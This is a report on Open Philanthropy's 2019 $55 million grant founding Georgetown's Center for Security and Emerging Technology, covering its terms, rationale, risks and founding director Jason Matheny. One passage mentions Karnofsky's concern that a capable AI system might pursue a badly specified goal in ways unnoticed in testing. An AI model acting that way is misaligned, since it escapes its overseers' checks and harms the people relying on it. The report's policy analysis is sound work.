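# Open Philanthropy's 2019 Grant Founding Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

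## The grant and the parties to it

In January 2019 the American foundation Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University, in Washington, D.C., $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on new technologies and national security. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who until 2018 had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. Georgetown placed the center in its Walsh School of Foreign Service, which prepares students for careers in diplomacy, intelligence and international affairs. In its launch announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the university called CSET the largest American center on artificial intelligence (AI) and policy.

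People still argue about the grant, mostly because a single donor funded an institution meant to advise the government. Critics ask whether that donor steers the research. Another concern is how much the center depended on Matheny, which Open Philanthropy itself raised in writing when it made the grant.

### Open Philanthropy and its money

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities that do a great deal of good per dollar, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In 2019 its full name was the Open Philanthropy Project, and on 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It announced the change in *Open Philanthropy Is Now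 Coefficient Giving*, where it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

Most large donors give to causes they already care about, but Open Philanthropy's staff first compare causes on three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money other philanthropists put into it, and how far extra money would help. By 2018, this method had led them to fund an odd-looking mix of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness, scientific research, and work on the risks of advanced AI, which they had begun to support in 2015.

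This way of choosing has much in common with effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time, and then try to do it. Many of them hold that people's welfare counts equally wherever they live, and some extend this to people not yet born. They have therefore tended to focus on global poverty, factory farming and catastrophes that could cut off humanity's future, including disasters from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also funds the movement itself. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2019) named the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours among the year's major grantees. Open Philanthropy's description of the CSET grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, does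 not use the movement's name, but the staff wrote there that Matheny broadly shared their interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible".

In that description Open Philanthropy "recommended" the $55 million, a word that reflects how its grants are usually funded. Staff investigate a possible grant and decide what they think it should pay for. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explains that they then typically send a recommendation to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives the charity money permanently, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later advises the charity on where to send the money. The charity legally owns the money and makes the final decision. Some recommendations go instead to Good Ventures, which has no employees and relies largely on Open Philanthropy's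 staff.

In practice, Open Philanthropy's recommendations are almost always followed. Over 99 percent of the grants it has recommended have gone through, according to its current guide for grantees, *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, and exceptions are most likely when there is a legal bar to paying the recipient. Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money in the donor-advised fund and also sit on the boards that govern Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists the CSET award among its own grants, in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, with the same wording about a recommendation. It is fair to say that Open Philanthropy made the grant, although it mainly directs Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune.

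Luke Muehlhauser was the Open Philanthropy employee responsible for the grant, its "grant investigator". He and CSET staff reviewed the public description of the grant before it appeared. That description, which both parties approved, is the fullest public account of the deal.

### A think tank inside a university

Think tanks research public policy and try to reach policymakers through reports, private briefings, testimony to Congress and comment in the press. *Think Tanks in Washington D.C.* (Gilroy 2012) describes their usual audience as policymakers, business people, journalists and the general public, and their work as ranging from analysis to open advocacy. Washington has one of the densest concentrations of think tanks in the world. At many of them, former officials write about policy while out of government, and future officials learn the subject before entering it.

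A free-standing think tank, such as the Brookings Institution or the RAND Corporation, is a separate legal entity. Its board appoints the president, and it raises and answers for its own funds. A center inside a university is usually not a separate entity. The university receives the grant and employs the staff, and a dean or provost stands between the donor and the center's director. The center's researchers can use the university's name and work with its faculty and students, and they normally come under its rules on academic freedom. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well those rules protect a center that depends on one donor.

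The university also takes a share for overhead, such as buildings, payroll and accounting. Open Philanthropy currently caps that share at 10 percent of direct costs for universities and usually at 15 percent for other grantees. The cap may have been different in 2019.

Georgetown University received the $55 million for CSET, which still describes itself as a policy research organization within the Walsh School. Joel Hellman, the school's dean, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, in 2019 that the new researchers could lecture in classes or teach as adjunct faculty. Matheny planned to take on graduate students as research fellows and to hire undergraduates to analyze data and review literature, according to Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. The Hoya reported that Open Philanthropy had made one earlier grant to Georgetown, of $250,000 for research on marijuana legalization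 and health.

### The terms and the launch plan

Georgetown announced the grant on 28 February 2019, and Muehlhauser (2019) posted a two-sentence notice, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, the same day. Under the public terms, Open Philanthropy would provide $55 million over five years to launch a center for policy analysis at the intersection of emerging technology and national and international security. CSET planned to offer nonpartisan technical analysis and advice to the government, the press and others.

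Matheny's examples of "emerging technologies" included AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, but the center would work on AI for its first two years. His reasons were that AI would have broad effects on security and that policymakers' demand for analysis of it had grown much faster than think tanks could supply it. CSET would expand to other topics once it had caught up with that demand. The two-year period was CSET's plan, while Open Philanthropy wrote only of an "initial focus" on AI and security.

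CSET had set itself three main goals, which Open Philanthropy listed in its account of the grant:

- to assess how key technologies were developing around the world, particularly in countries of interest to US policymakers;
- to write reports and give briefings for those policymakers, with practical options in them;
- to train and prepare staff, students, faculty and affiliates for key roles in the policy community.

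The last of these set CSET apart from an organization that only does research. It meant that people who left the center for government jobs would count as a result of the grant, and critics have since drawn attention to such careers.

Matheny divided the early research into three streams. The first, on scientific and industrial competitiveness, would cover how best to measure each country's strength in AI, using data on investment, publications, data sets and hardware. The second, on talent and knowledge, would be about how to design trade and workforce policy for a global competition in AI, and how companies, universities and governments could best protect information from theft and misuse. The third would cover AI's effects on other strategic technologies, such as cyber operations, and how rival nations might avoid accidents and miscalculation.

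The Hoya reported that the center would open in fall 2019 with about 20 researchers. Its offices would be next to Georgetown's Law Center, near the Capitol and across the city from the main campus. Matheny called the location important because dealing with lawmakers was a central part of the job.

Much of the founding team had worked in national security. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans for cyber policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security before moving to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Helen Toner, the director of strategy and plans, had instead been a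 senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing for a research center at Oxford. Murdick and Toner both later ran CSET.

### How large the grant was

The Hoya called the award the largest that Open Philanthropy had ever made. Open Philanthropy more cautiously described it as large compared with its other individual grants to date, and attributed its size partly to the long commitment that a new center needs.

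The length of CSET's grant explains much of its size. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) had recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, in a deal that also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. That was $10 million a year, only slightly less than CSET's $11 million. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it often hesitated to provide too high a proportion of an organization's funding, but that it was comfortable with the OpenAI grant because the laboratory had significant money from elsewhere. CSET, by contrast, was starting from nothing on Open Philanthropy's grant.

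Both sums were much larger than most of the foundation's other AI grants. In 2017 it also gave $3.75 million over three years to a nonprofit doing technical research on AI safety (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*) and just under $2 million to a research group at Oxford (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*). The CSET grant is one of 37 that Open Philanthropy made between 2015 and 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists all 37, and the only two from 2019 are CSET and a renewal for 80,000 Hours.

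The grant was less dominant within Open Philanthropy's total giving, but still very large. Karnofsky reported well over $100 million in recommendations for 2018 across six main fields, plus about $70 million for charities connected with GiveWell. He counted CSET in that year, although the award date was January 2019, so it may have made up as much as half of the six-field total. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he called it the largest AI recommendation of 2019 and noted that the previous review had already included it. Comparisons between the two years need to account for this overlap. Total recommendations for 2019 came to over $200 million, and the staff handled 311 grants. If those two figures cover the same awards, the average was more than $640,000, and Georgetown received dozens of times that amount.

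Open Philanthropy also recorded the full $55 million at once, although CSET would spend it over five years. Open Philanthropy noted that even with this grant, its giving on AI risks remained smaller on an annual basis than its giving in global health or scientific research.

### Timeline

The dates of later funding below come from Open Philanthropy's records for January 2021, Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. The date of the 2025 change of director comes from CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*.

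- 2015: Matheny becomes director of IARPA. Open Philanthropy begins funding work on AI risks.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy recommends $30 million for OpenAI.
- June 2017: Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell.
- 2018: Congress creates the National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny later serves. Matheny leaves IARPA.
- January 2019: Open Philanthropy awards Georgetown $55 million to launch CSET.
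- 28 February 2019: Georgetown announces the grant.
- November 2019: The Hewlett Foundation awards $2 million for CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity.
- January 2021: Open Philanthropy recommends $8 million in general support for CSET.
- 2021: Matheny leaves CSET for the White House, and Murdick takes over the center.
- August 2021: Open Philanthropy recommends a further $38.92 million over three years.
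- 2022: Matheny becomes president of the RAND Corporation.
- 2 September 2025: Toner succeeds Murdick, as interim executive director.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy changes its name.
- August 2026: CSET is still publishing from within the Walsh School.

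## Open Philanthropy's case for a Washington center on AI and security

Open Philanthropy published only a few paragraphs arguing for the CSET grant and proposed no AI policy in them. The staff thought that governments would soon have to make decisions about AI and that nobody could yet say which decisions were right, so they considered it worth paying for good advisers in advance.

### The argument step by step

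In outline, Open Philanthropy reasoned as follows:

1. If AI research keeps progressing quickly, people will demand government action on it more and more often.
2. What governments do, for instance through large funding decisions or regulation, could greatly change how much good or harm AI does.
3. Which actions would help depends on details that are hard to foresee.
4. Policymakers therefore need people who can explain AI's benefits and risks to them, and how these bear on the policies they are considering.
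5. CSET's team was uniquely well placed to do this, and no better chance was likely to come along for some time.

The forecast about government action has held up well. In 2025, Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that governments, especially those of the United States and China, had begun to prioritize AI competitiveness and access to semiconductors after the launch of ChatGPT.

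Open Philanthropy was thinking about advice "over the long run", which is a reason to fund a center before anyone knows which policies would help. A donor who wanted advice right away might do better to wait, since the advisers wouldn't know either. But a new research center needs years to hire people, learn its subject and win the trust of officials, so a donor who waits until the questions are clear will probably be too late to build one. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar point about philanthropy in general in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where he wrote that it is especially good at giving fields and institutions steady support while they grow. That requires donors to back groups largely for their leadership and mission, without expecting immediate plans for impact.

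Karnofsky also explained there why the foundation thought slightly better policy could be so valuable. He was mainly concerned with "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He put the chance of its arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more, but was highly confident only that it was at least 1 percent. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but thought that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse it, or that a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways nobody had noticed in testing. He considered a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely and called much of his own reasoning highly debatable. The case for CSET is uncertain for the same reasons, because the value of good advice depends on how much is at stake.

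There was at least one encouraging precedent. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2020, described a task force that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded as the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991. Its members, including future defense secretary Ash Carter, studied what might happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal and presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

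Muehlhauser used the story only to show how much good technology policy can do, and he warned against reading it as a guide to AI. AI advisers in 2019 had no goal as clear as keeping Soviet warheads from terrorists. Hardly anyone opposed that goal, so better information led fairly directly to a policy.

### Danzig's argument that superiority is not security

Open Philanthropy said that national security and foreign policy circles often cared too much about technological superiority, or having better technology than any rival. It took this criticism from *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank.

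Danzig accepted that the US military had strong reasons to seek superiority, including that superior weapons deter enemies. But deterrence only works on someone who is deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent a software error or the accidental release of a pathogen.

Danzig also argued that progress toward superiority makes such accidents more likely. New military systems are complex and opaque, and they interact with other systems in unfamiliar ways. Rivals tend to copy new systems soon after they appear, which adds to the number of interacting systems, some of them belonging to states that spend less on safety than the United States does. He expected the American national security establishment to lose control of some of what it builds, through accidents, sabotage and what he called emergent effects.

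Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with Danzig, gives an example of an accident. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer mistook a British jet for a hostile target. The human operator did not override it in time, and the jet's two crewmen died. The Army ordered its batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, and its battery killed a US Navy pilot. Danzig thought that a human "in the loop", who defense officials often say will keep such weapons under control, provided little and shrinking protection, partly because the operator sees only the data the machine supplies.

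In a passage that Open Philanthropy quoted, Danzig defined emergent effects as attributes "not identifiable in any individual component of a system" that appear in the system as a whole. Such effects can happen even if every part of the system works as its designers intended. His example was the outbreak of the First World War. Railways, telegraphs and mass conscription allowed each great power to put a huge army in the field quickly, which put pressure on all of them to strike first. The German plans were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals told him it was impossible.

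Cyber weapons can create similar pressure today. Attackers build a weapon around particular flaws in an enemy's software, and must use it or lose it once the enemy starts to fix those flaws. Open Philanthropy named "use it or lose it" first strikes and arms races as emergent effects that advanced AI might have. It added that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse.

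Danzig saw no way to eliminate these dangers, but he thought the United States could reduce the damage. He wanted the military to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to build systems that do less harm when they fail. He also wanted it to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties, since a virus or an AI system that another country releases by accident could harm Americans too.

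The report also reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny used at IARPA before starting a research program. Its questions included how soon a rival nation could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the agency would regret having developed it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the program. Matheny had thus already considered Danzig's concerns in his government work when Open Philanthropy decided to fund him.

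Danzig wrote that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he described. His examples make a good case that officials were neglecting a real danger, but they don't show how large it is. His report also made the case for CSET less neutral than the five steps above suggest. Open Philanthropy had no particular law in mind, but it wanted policymakers to be well informed and to worry more about accidents and emergent effects. It praised CSET's team as able to give "safety-conscious" advice.

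### Earlier grants for AI policy

Open Philanthropy had paid for some of the work on *Technology Roulette*. In August 2017 it recommended $260,000 for CNAS so that Danzig could revise and publish the manuscript, hold a workshop, and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The main reason it gave was that its staff broadly agreed with him. In its description of the CSET grant, it mentioned only that it had funded "outreach about the report". Danzig had written his draft before the money came, so the grant didn't determine his conclusions. But the report is weak independent evidence for Open Philanthropy's view, since the foundation chose to support it mainly because its staff already agreed.

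The foundation had been looking into AI policy for over a year by then. In May 2016, Karnofsky and Helen Toner, then an analyst on his staff, spoke to two technologists at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as part of an early investigation into how to support work on AI policy and strategy (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula*, 2016). In a later talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the program officer for AI, separated the risk that AI systems will not do what people want from "strategic" risks, which depend on how powerful actors respond to advanced AI. CSET would work mostly on strategic risks.

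Muehlhauser's list of AI governance grants has 18 entries from 2015 to 2018. By his rough estimate, only seven went almost entirely to governance, and the rest also paid for other work, such as technical research. The table below shows eight of the smaller grants. The details for all but the 2017 Danzig grant come from several other records, including Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) and *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, and Good Ventures' *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts*, *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* and *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

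| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Preliminary work by Peter Eckersley on policy questions about AI progress | Good Ventures |
| December 2016 | AI Impacts, a small research group | $32,000 | Strategic questions about risks from advanced AI | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Two research fellows for three years, other research and meetings | Open Philanthropy |
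| July 2017 | Yale University | $299,320 | Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI | Good Ventures |
| August 2017 | CNAS | $260,000 | Danzig's manuscript, workshop and speeches | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | University of Oxford | $429,770 | Dafoe's research after he left Yale | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | Two-year renewal | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2018 | CNAS | $400,352 | Danzig's further outreach to officials | Good Ventures |

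In July 2018 the foundation also began supporting seminars on AI policy at the Wilson Center, a nonpartisan policy forum in Washington. The audience included congressional and executive branch staff, as well as some members of Congress. Open Philanthropy renewed that support in 2020 with $368,440 over two years.

The eight grants in the table total about $3.3 million, and CSET received roughly 17 times as much. Most of the foundation's AI money before CSET had gone to grants outside the table. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* put AI giving for 2017 at about $40 million. Most of that was the OpenAI grant, and another $6.5 million went to three groups doing technical safety research. The three 2017 grants in the table make up about 5 percent of that year's total. When CSET opened, Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported that Open Philanthropy had given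 over $110 million on AI risks, including the Georgetown grant. The Georgetown grant therefore accounted for as much as half of that amount.

The jump in size seems less surprising given the foundation's work on pandemics. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported a $16 million grant to the Center for Health Security and said the biosecurity program wanted to build capacity in independent policy research and advocacy. In the same year, the foundation gave $5.56 million to start a center for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. It had therefore already funded a large policy center and a new university center, though never both in one grant. Its biosecurity funding in 2017 also went to another Georgetown center, the Center for Global Health Science and Security. The Hoya missed this when it reported only one earlier grant to the university.

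### Was there a search for a Washington institution?

Open Philanthropy's published plans don't describe a search for a Washington institution, so seeing these grants as steps toward CSET is best understood as hindsight.

In his 2016 post, Karnofsky said he wanted more institutions with strong policy expertise to think about transformative AI. They would work through possible scenarios, consider how governments and companies should react in each, and work with AI researchers to look for signs that a scenario was becoming more likely. He was also interested in supporting institutions that could offer credible public analysis of whether and when governments should regulate AI. The institutions he described are quite close to what CSET became, but he did not mention Washington or propose a center on national security.

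The annual plans contain even less. In the plan for 2016, Alexander Berger was to explore several areas of science and technology policy, "potentially including advanced artificial intelligence". Karnofsky reported a year later that Berger had spent less time on this than planned because he was supporting other programs, helping the foundation separate from GiveWell and working on malaria research grants. The plan for 2017 was to continue the AI work much as before. The plan for 2018 was to make more grants in the existing fields and to make hiring a major priority, with no mention of a new AI policy institution. Karnofsky's review of 2018 did not explain how the foundation had found CSET.

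The reviews cover each program in only a few lines, so the staff may have searched without mentioning it. But Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that spending on AI governance varied greatly from year to year, depending on staff time and especially on "which opportunities happen to be available and discovered". Most likely, Open Philanthropy had noticed the gap by 2016, spent two years making small grants to individual experts, and then moved quickly when someone it trusted was ready to build an institution.

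### Hits-based giving and sign uncertainty

Open Philanthropy called CSET "an excellent bet" within its "hits-based" framework. Hits-based giving means funding projects that will probably fail, because the few that succeed may do enough good to make up for the rest. In Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018), Karnofsky gave the example of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded research on improved crops. That research is widely believed to have led to the Green Revolution and saved more than a billion people from starvation. He said a donor could try ten projects like that and still be happy with the results if only one worked.

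This reasoning is easiest to accept when a failed project loses only money. In AI policy, a project might achieve its aim and still make things worse. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make countries richer and more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe.

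In a footnote Open Philanthropy showed how much this matters with a simple calculation. Take a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of having no effect and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value, meaning the average result weighted by probability, is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.

Now suppose that the chance of no effect is only 40 percent, and that there is a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The chance of success is still 40 percent. The expected value becomes

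(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

A large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm, but the 20 percent chance of harm lowers the expected value as much as halving the chance of success would, so each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much. If harm were as likely as success, the grant's expected value would be zero, however large the possible benefit. Open Philanthropy wants a minimum amount of good per dollar, so sign uncertainty can rule out a goal that otherwise looks attractive. Muehlhauser had run into this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other fields, including technical AI safety research.

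A variation on his example shows why this favors advice over campaigning for a fixed policy. Imagine an AI law that is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. A campaign for the law has an expected value of zero, even if it is certain to succeed. But suppose the government first asks an adviser who can tell good laws from bad ones 80 percent of the time, and passes the law only if the adviser approves. The expected value is then

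(0.5 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.5 × 0.2 × 100) = 30 units.

Because the gain comes from being able to say no, Muehlhauser listed "better-informed AI governance training and advice" among the foundation's priorities, citing CSET as an example, alongside research on which goals would be worth pursuing.

Still, advice only partly avoids the problem. In the example, an adviser who is right half the time adds nothing, and one who is right less often causes harm. Nobody could measure how reliable CSET's advice on transformative AI would be, because there were no past cases to check it against. CSET could build a record on more ordinary questions, but doing well on those wouldn't guarantee good judgment about transformative AI.

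Officials also don't always follow their advisers' conclusions, and they may use a report for purposes its writers would oppose. Muehlhauser counted data-driven studies of semiconductor supply chains among the work he had found helpful. Such a study could be equally useful to officials who want to cooperate with a rival on safety and to those who want to cut the rival off from computer chips. Whether more accurate information does good depends partly on what its readers want, and Open Philanthropy had just said that many of them wanted superiority too much. Muehlhauser conceded that even the helpful work typically came with "some remaining sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether its overall effect was good or bad.

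### The grant might be too early

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about the grant. Apart from the risk of losing Matheny and the usual difficulties of a new organization, it was mainly worried about timing. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative, and it thought the grant could easily prove premature as a way to get useful advice to policymakers.

Open Philanthropy's only answer to this doubt was that the grant was a good bet despite its risks. That seems reasonable if the risk is that the center turns out to be useless, since hits-based giving can tolerate failures of that kind. CSET also planned to begin with things it could count, such as investment, publications and hardware, and those figures would be useful even if transformative AI were a century away. Muehlhauser later said that much of the foundation's AI governance funding would go to immediate, manageable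 issues, as long as the work had a decent chance of improving the long-run outcome.

The other worry about timing was that CSET might attract too much attention. Open Philanthropy thought that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might be harmful in 2019, and that a center on AI and security could help bring it about. Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that regulation could slow down AI systems that were doing a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also thought that people paid to discuss the misuse of AI have a bad incentive, because they benefit from public attention whether or not it leads to good policy.

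His answer was that AI risks had already received so much attention that premature regulation was possible even without a new institution. In that case a credible institution could improve the debate, even if it only ended up "making the case against such things for the foreseeable future". This is a good reply because it compares having the institution with officials considering regulation without it. Open Philanthropy's 2019 reply was weaker. It believed that CSET shared its caution and was well placed to communicate carefully, which depended on trusting the people involved. A binding promise to avoid encouraging regulation would have been worse, though, because it would have given the donor a say in the center's conclusions.

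The foundation's other grants show how hard it is to inform officials about AI without also drawing attention to it. In one published description of the February 2020 Wilson Center renewal, Open Philanthropy hoped that the seminars would help "inform AI policy discussions". In the other, Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)*, the hope is that they will "raise the salience of AI policy" in Washington. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had listed more attention to AI as a possible way for CSET to do harm. The two positions are compatible only if officials can pay more attention to AI without rushing to regulate it.

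### Could a security center feed the rivalry?

Open Philanthropy feared arms races, yet it was paying for a center that would measure each country's strength in AI and report the results to the American government. Officials who already believed the United States was racing China could use those measurements to argue for faster AI development. Open Philanthropy did not discuss this objection in its account of the grant.

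Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, made a general version of this argument a few months after the grant. In a Foreign Affairs article summarized by CNAS (2019), he said the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe AI systems in a hurry, not that the country would fall behind. Scharre was writing about how people talked about AI, not about CSET, but a center whose first line of research was scientific and industrial competitiveness could easily contribute to that talk. CSET's mission also differed from Danzig's advice. Danzig thought the most demanding task was to cooperate with opponents on safety, while CSET's main audience would be American policymakers.

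A lot depends on what those policymakers would have heard without CSET. They were already worried about Chinese AI, and other experts would have kept briefing them. The center also planned to study how rival nations might avoid accidents and miscalculation, which few people hoping for a race would have funded. Careful measurement can calm officials as well as alarm them. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race under the traditional definition, which officials can learn only if someone has examined the spending.

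Open Philanthropy evidently took Scharre's concern seriously. Muehlhauser listed a 2019 work by Scharre, along with Danzig's report, among the writings on AI competition and accidents he had found helpful, and the foundation funded Scharre's work at CNAS twice in 2020. So it supported people who warned against racing as well as a center that tracked the competitors. This makes it unlikely that the foundation wanted a race, though there was still a risk that officials would use CSET's work to justify one.

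### How Open Philanthropy later described this period

In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that few philanthropists worked on AI safety when the foundation started in 2015, and that there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome. They quoted Muehlhauser's questions about regulation and faster progress to show how much had been uncertain. Because of that uncertainty, they wrote, the foundation had supported academic research, set up institutions to investigate possible policies, and helped people prepare for careers in the field. It gave grantees a lot of freedom and ended up funding people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies, which Berger and Oehlsen considered an advantage.

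This is a fair description of the thinking behind CSET, though it makes the early grants sound more like a single strategy than the annual plans do. The foundation also became more willing to see governments act. In 2019 it worried that regulation might come too soon, but by 2025 Berger and Oehlsen believed there were many policies governments "can and should use right now" against catastrophic risks, although they still opposed much of the regulation aimed at smaller harms. They also thought it very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. That is compatible with Danzig's warning, since he never asked the United States to give up its lead, but it is closer to the language of superiority than anything in the foundation's case for CSET.

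## Why Jason Matheny left government service to lead the center

Jason Matheny came to national security from public health. He had studied art history at the University of Chicago and planned to become an architect. Matheny (2017) told effective altruists that he gave up that plan soon after college, when he found a stray copy of the World Bank's 1993 report on health and development. The report compared health programs by how much healthy life they provided per dollar. He learned from it that some could save a life for less than about $1,000, and that the best achieved vastly more per dollar than the worst.

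He then worked for several years on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mostly in South Asia. In 2004 he co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that promotes meat grown from animal cells, and ran it on weekends. He was far too optimistic about the technology. In the Business for Good Podcast's *From Cultivated Meat to National Security*, the host teased him that whenever anyone asked when the meat would reach shops, the answer had been five years.

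He had already begun to worry about another technology, the synthesis of viruses. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from its chemical parts, the first time a virus had been made this way. Polio vaccines already existed, but Matheny and many of his colleagues feared that someone would use the method to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza. He later told the podcast that he saw no reason in principle why an engineered virus couldn't be as deadly as rabies and as contagious as measles. Humanity had survived every natural pandemic and usually learned from its mistakes, so he decided to concentrate on the few disasters from which it could not recover.

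This work led him to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival and later received funding from Open Philanthropy. Matheny didn't think he was especially good at the research. He said he joined the government because he thought he could do more by steering money to people he considered smarter, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### What Matheny did at IARPA

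Matheny joined IARPA in the late 2000s. He worked there as a program manager, an associate office director and an office director before becoming director in 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jason Matheny*.

IARPA pays universities and companies to solve problems for the 18 US intelligence agencies. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, Matheny explained that IARPA gives program managers a budget and a lot of freedom to choose the problems. A good problem has roughly a 5 to 50 percent chance of being solved. Several teams work on it at once, and each year the agency stops paying those that aren't succeeding. This approach is much like hits-based giving, although IARPA can usually measure its results much sooner than a donor trying to improve AI policy.

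His own specialty was forecasting. He had read *Expert Political Judgment*, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 20 years of predictions about world events and found many were hardly better than chance. Matheny thought the government spent remarkably little on improving forecasts, given that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had cost trillions of dollars. IARPA therefore ran tournaments to compare how well different methods predicted real events.

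Crowds did well in them. Matheny explained the result by splitting each person's judgment into parts:

judgment = truth + random error + systematic bias

Averaging many judgments cancels much of the random error. If 100 people make independent errors of similar size, the typical random error of their average is a tenth of one person's. Bias cancels only if people have different sources of information and think about the problem differently. Some people in the tournaments, called "superforecasters", were consistently more accurate than others. Averaging their judgments worked better still, but picking out the single best forecaster did not.

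Thousands of intelligence analysts used IARPA's crowdsourcing tools between about 2009 and 2019, but Matheny knew of no comparable American effort by the time of the interview. He thought such projects fade without a protected budget and support from senior leaders, because managers have little reason to want anyone checking their accuracy. He had seen that officials don't necessarily adopt better analysis when someone offers it, and CSET faced the same risk.

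Through his work inside and outside IARPA, Matheny gained experience in both AI funding and AI policy. Eaves (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the agency was best known for its research on quantum computing and machine learning. According to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, he also helped lead the White House's 2016 national plan for AI research and joined the White House Select Committee on AI in 2018.

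### When Matheny left, and when planning began

Matheny's departure from IARPA was routine. On 14 August 2018, Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, named Stacey Dixon to succeed Matheny. According to the announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Stacey Dixon to be next director of IARPA*, Matheny was leaving at the end of his designated term, which Nextgov's *IARPA Gets a New Director* (2018) gave as three years. Matheny kept one official role, as a member of the National Security Commission on AI.

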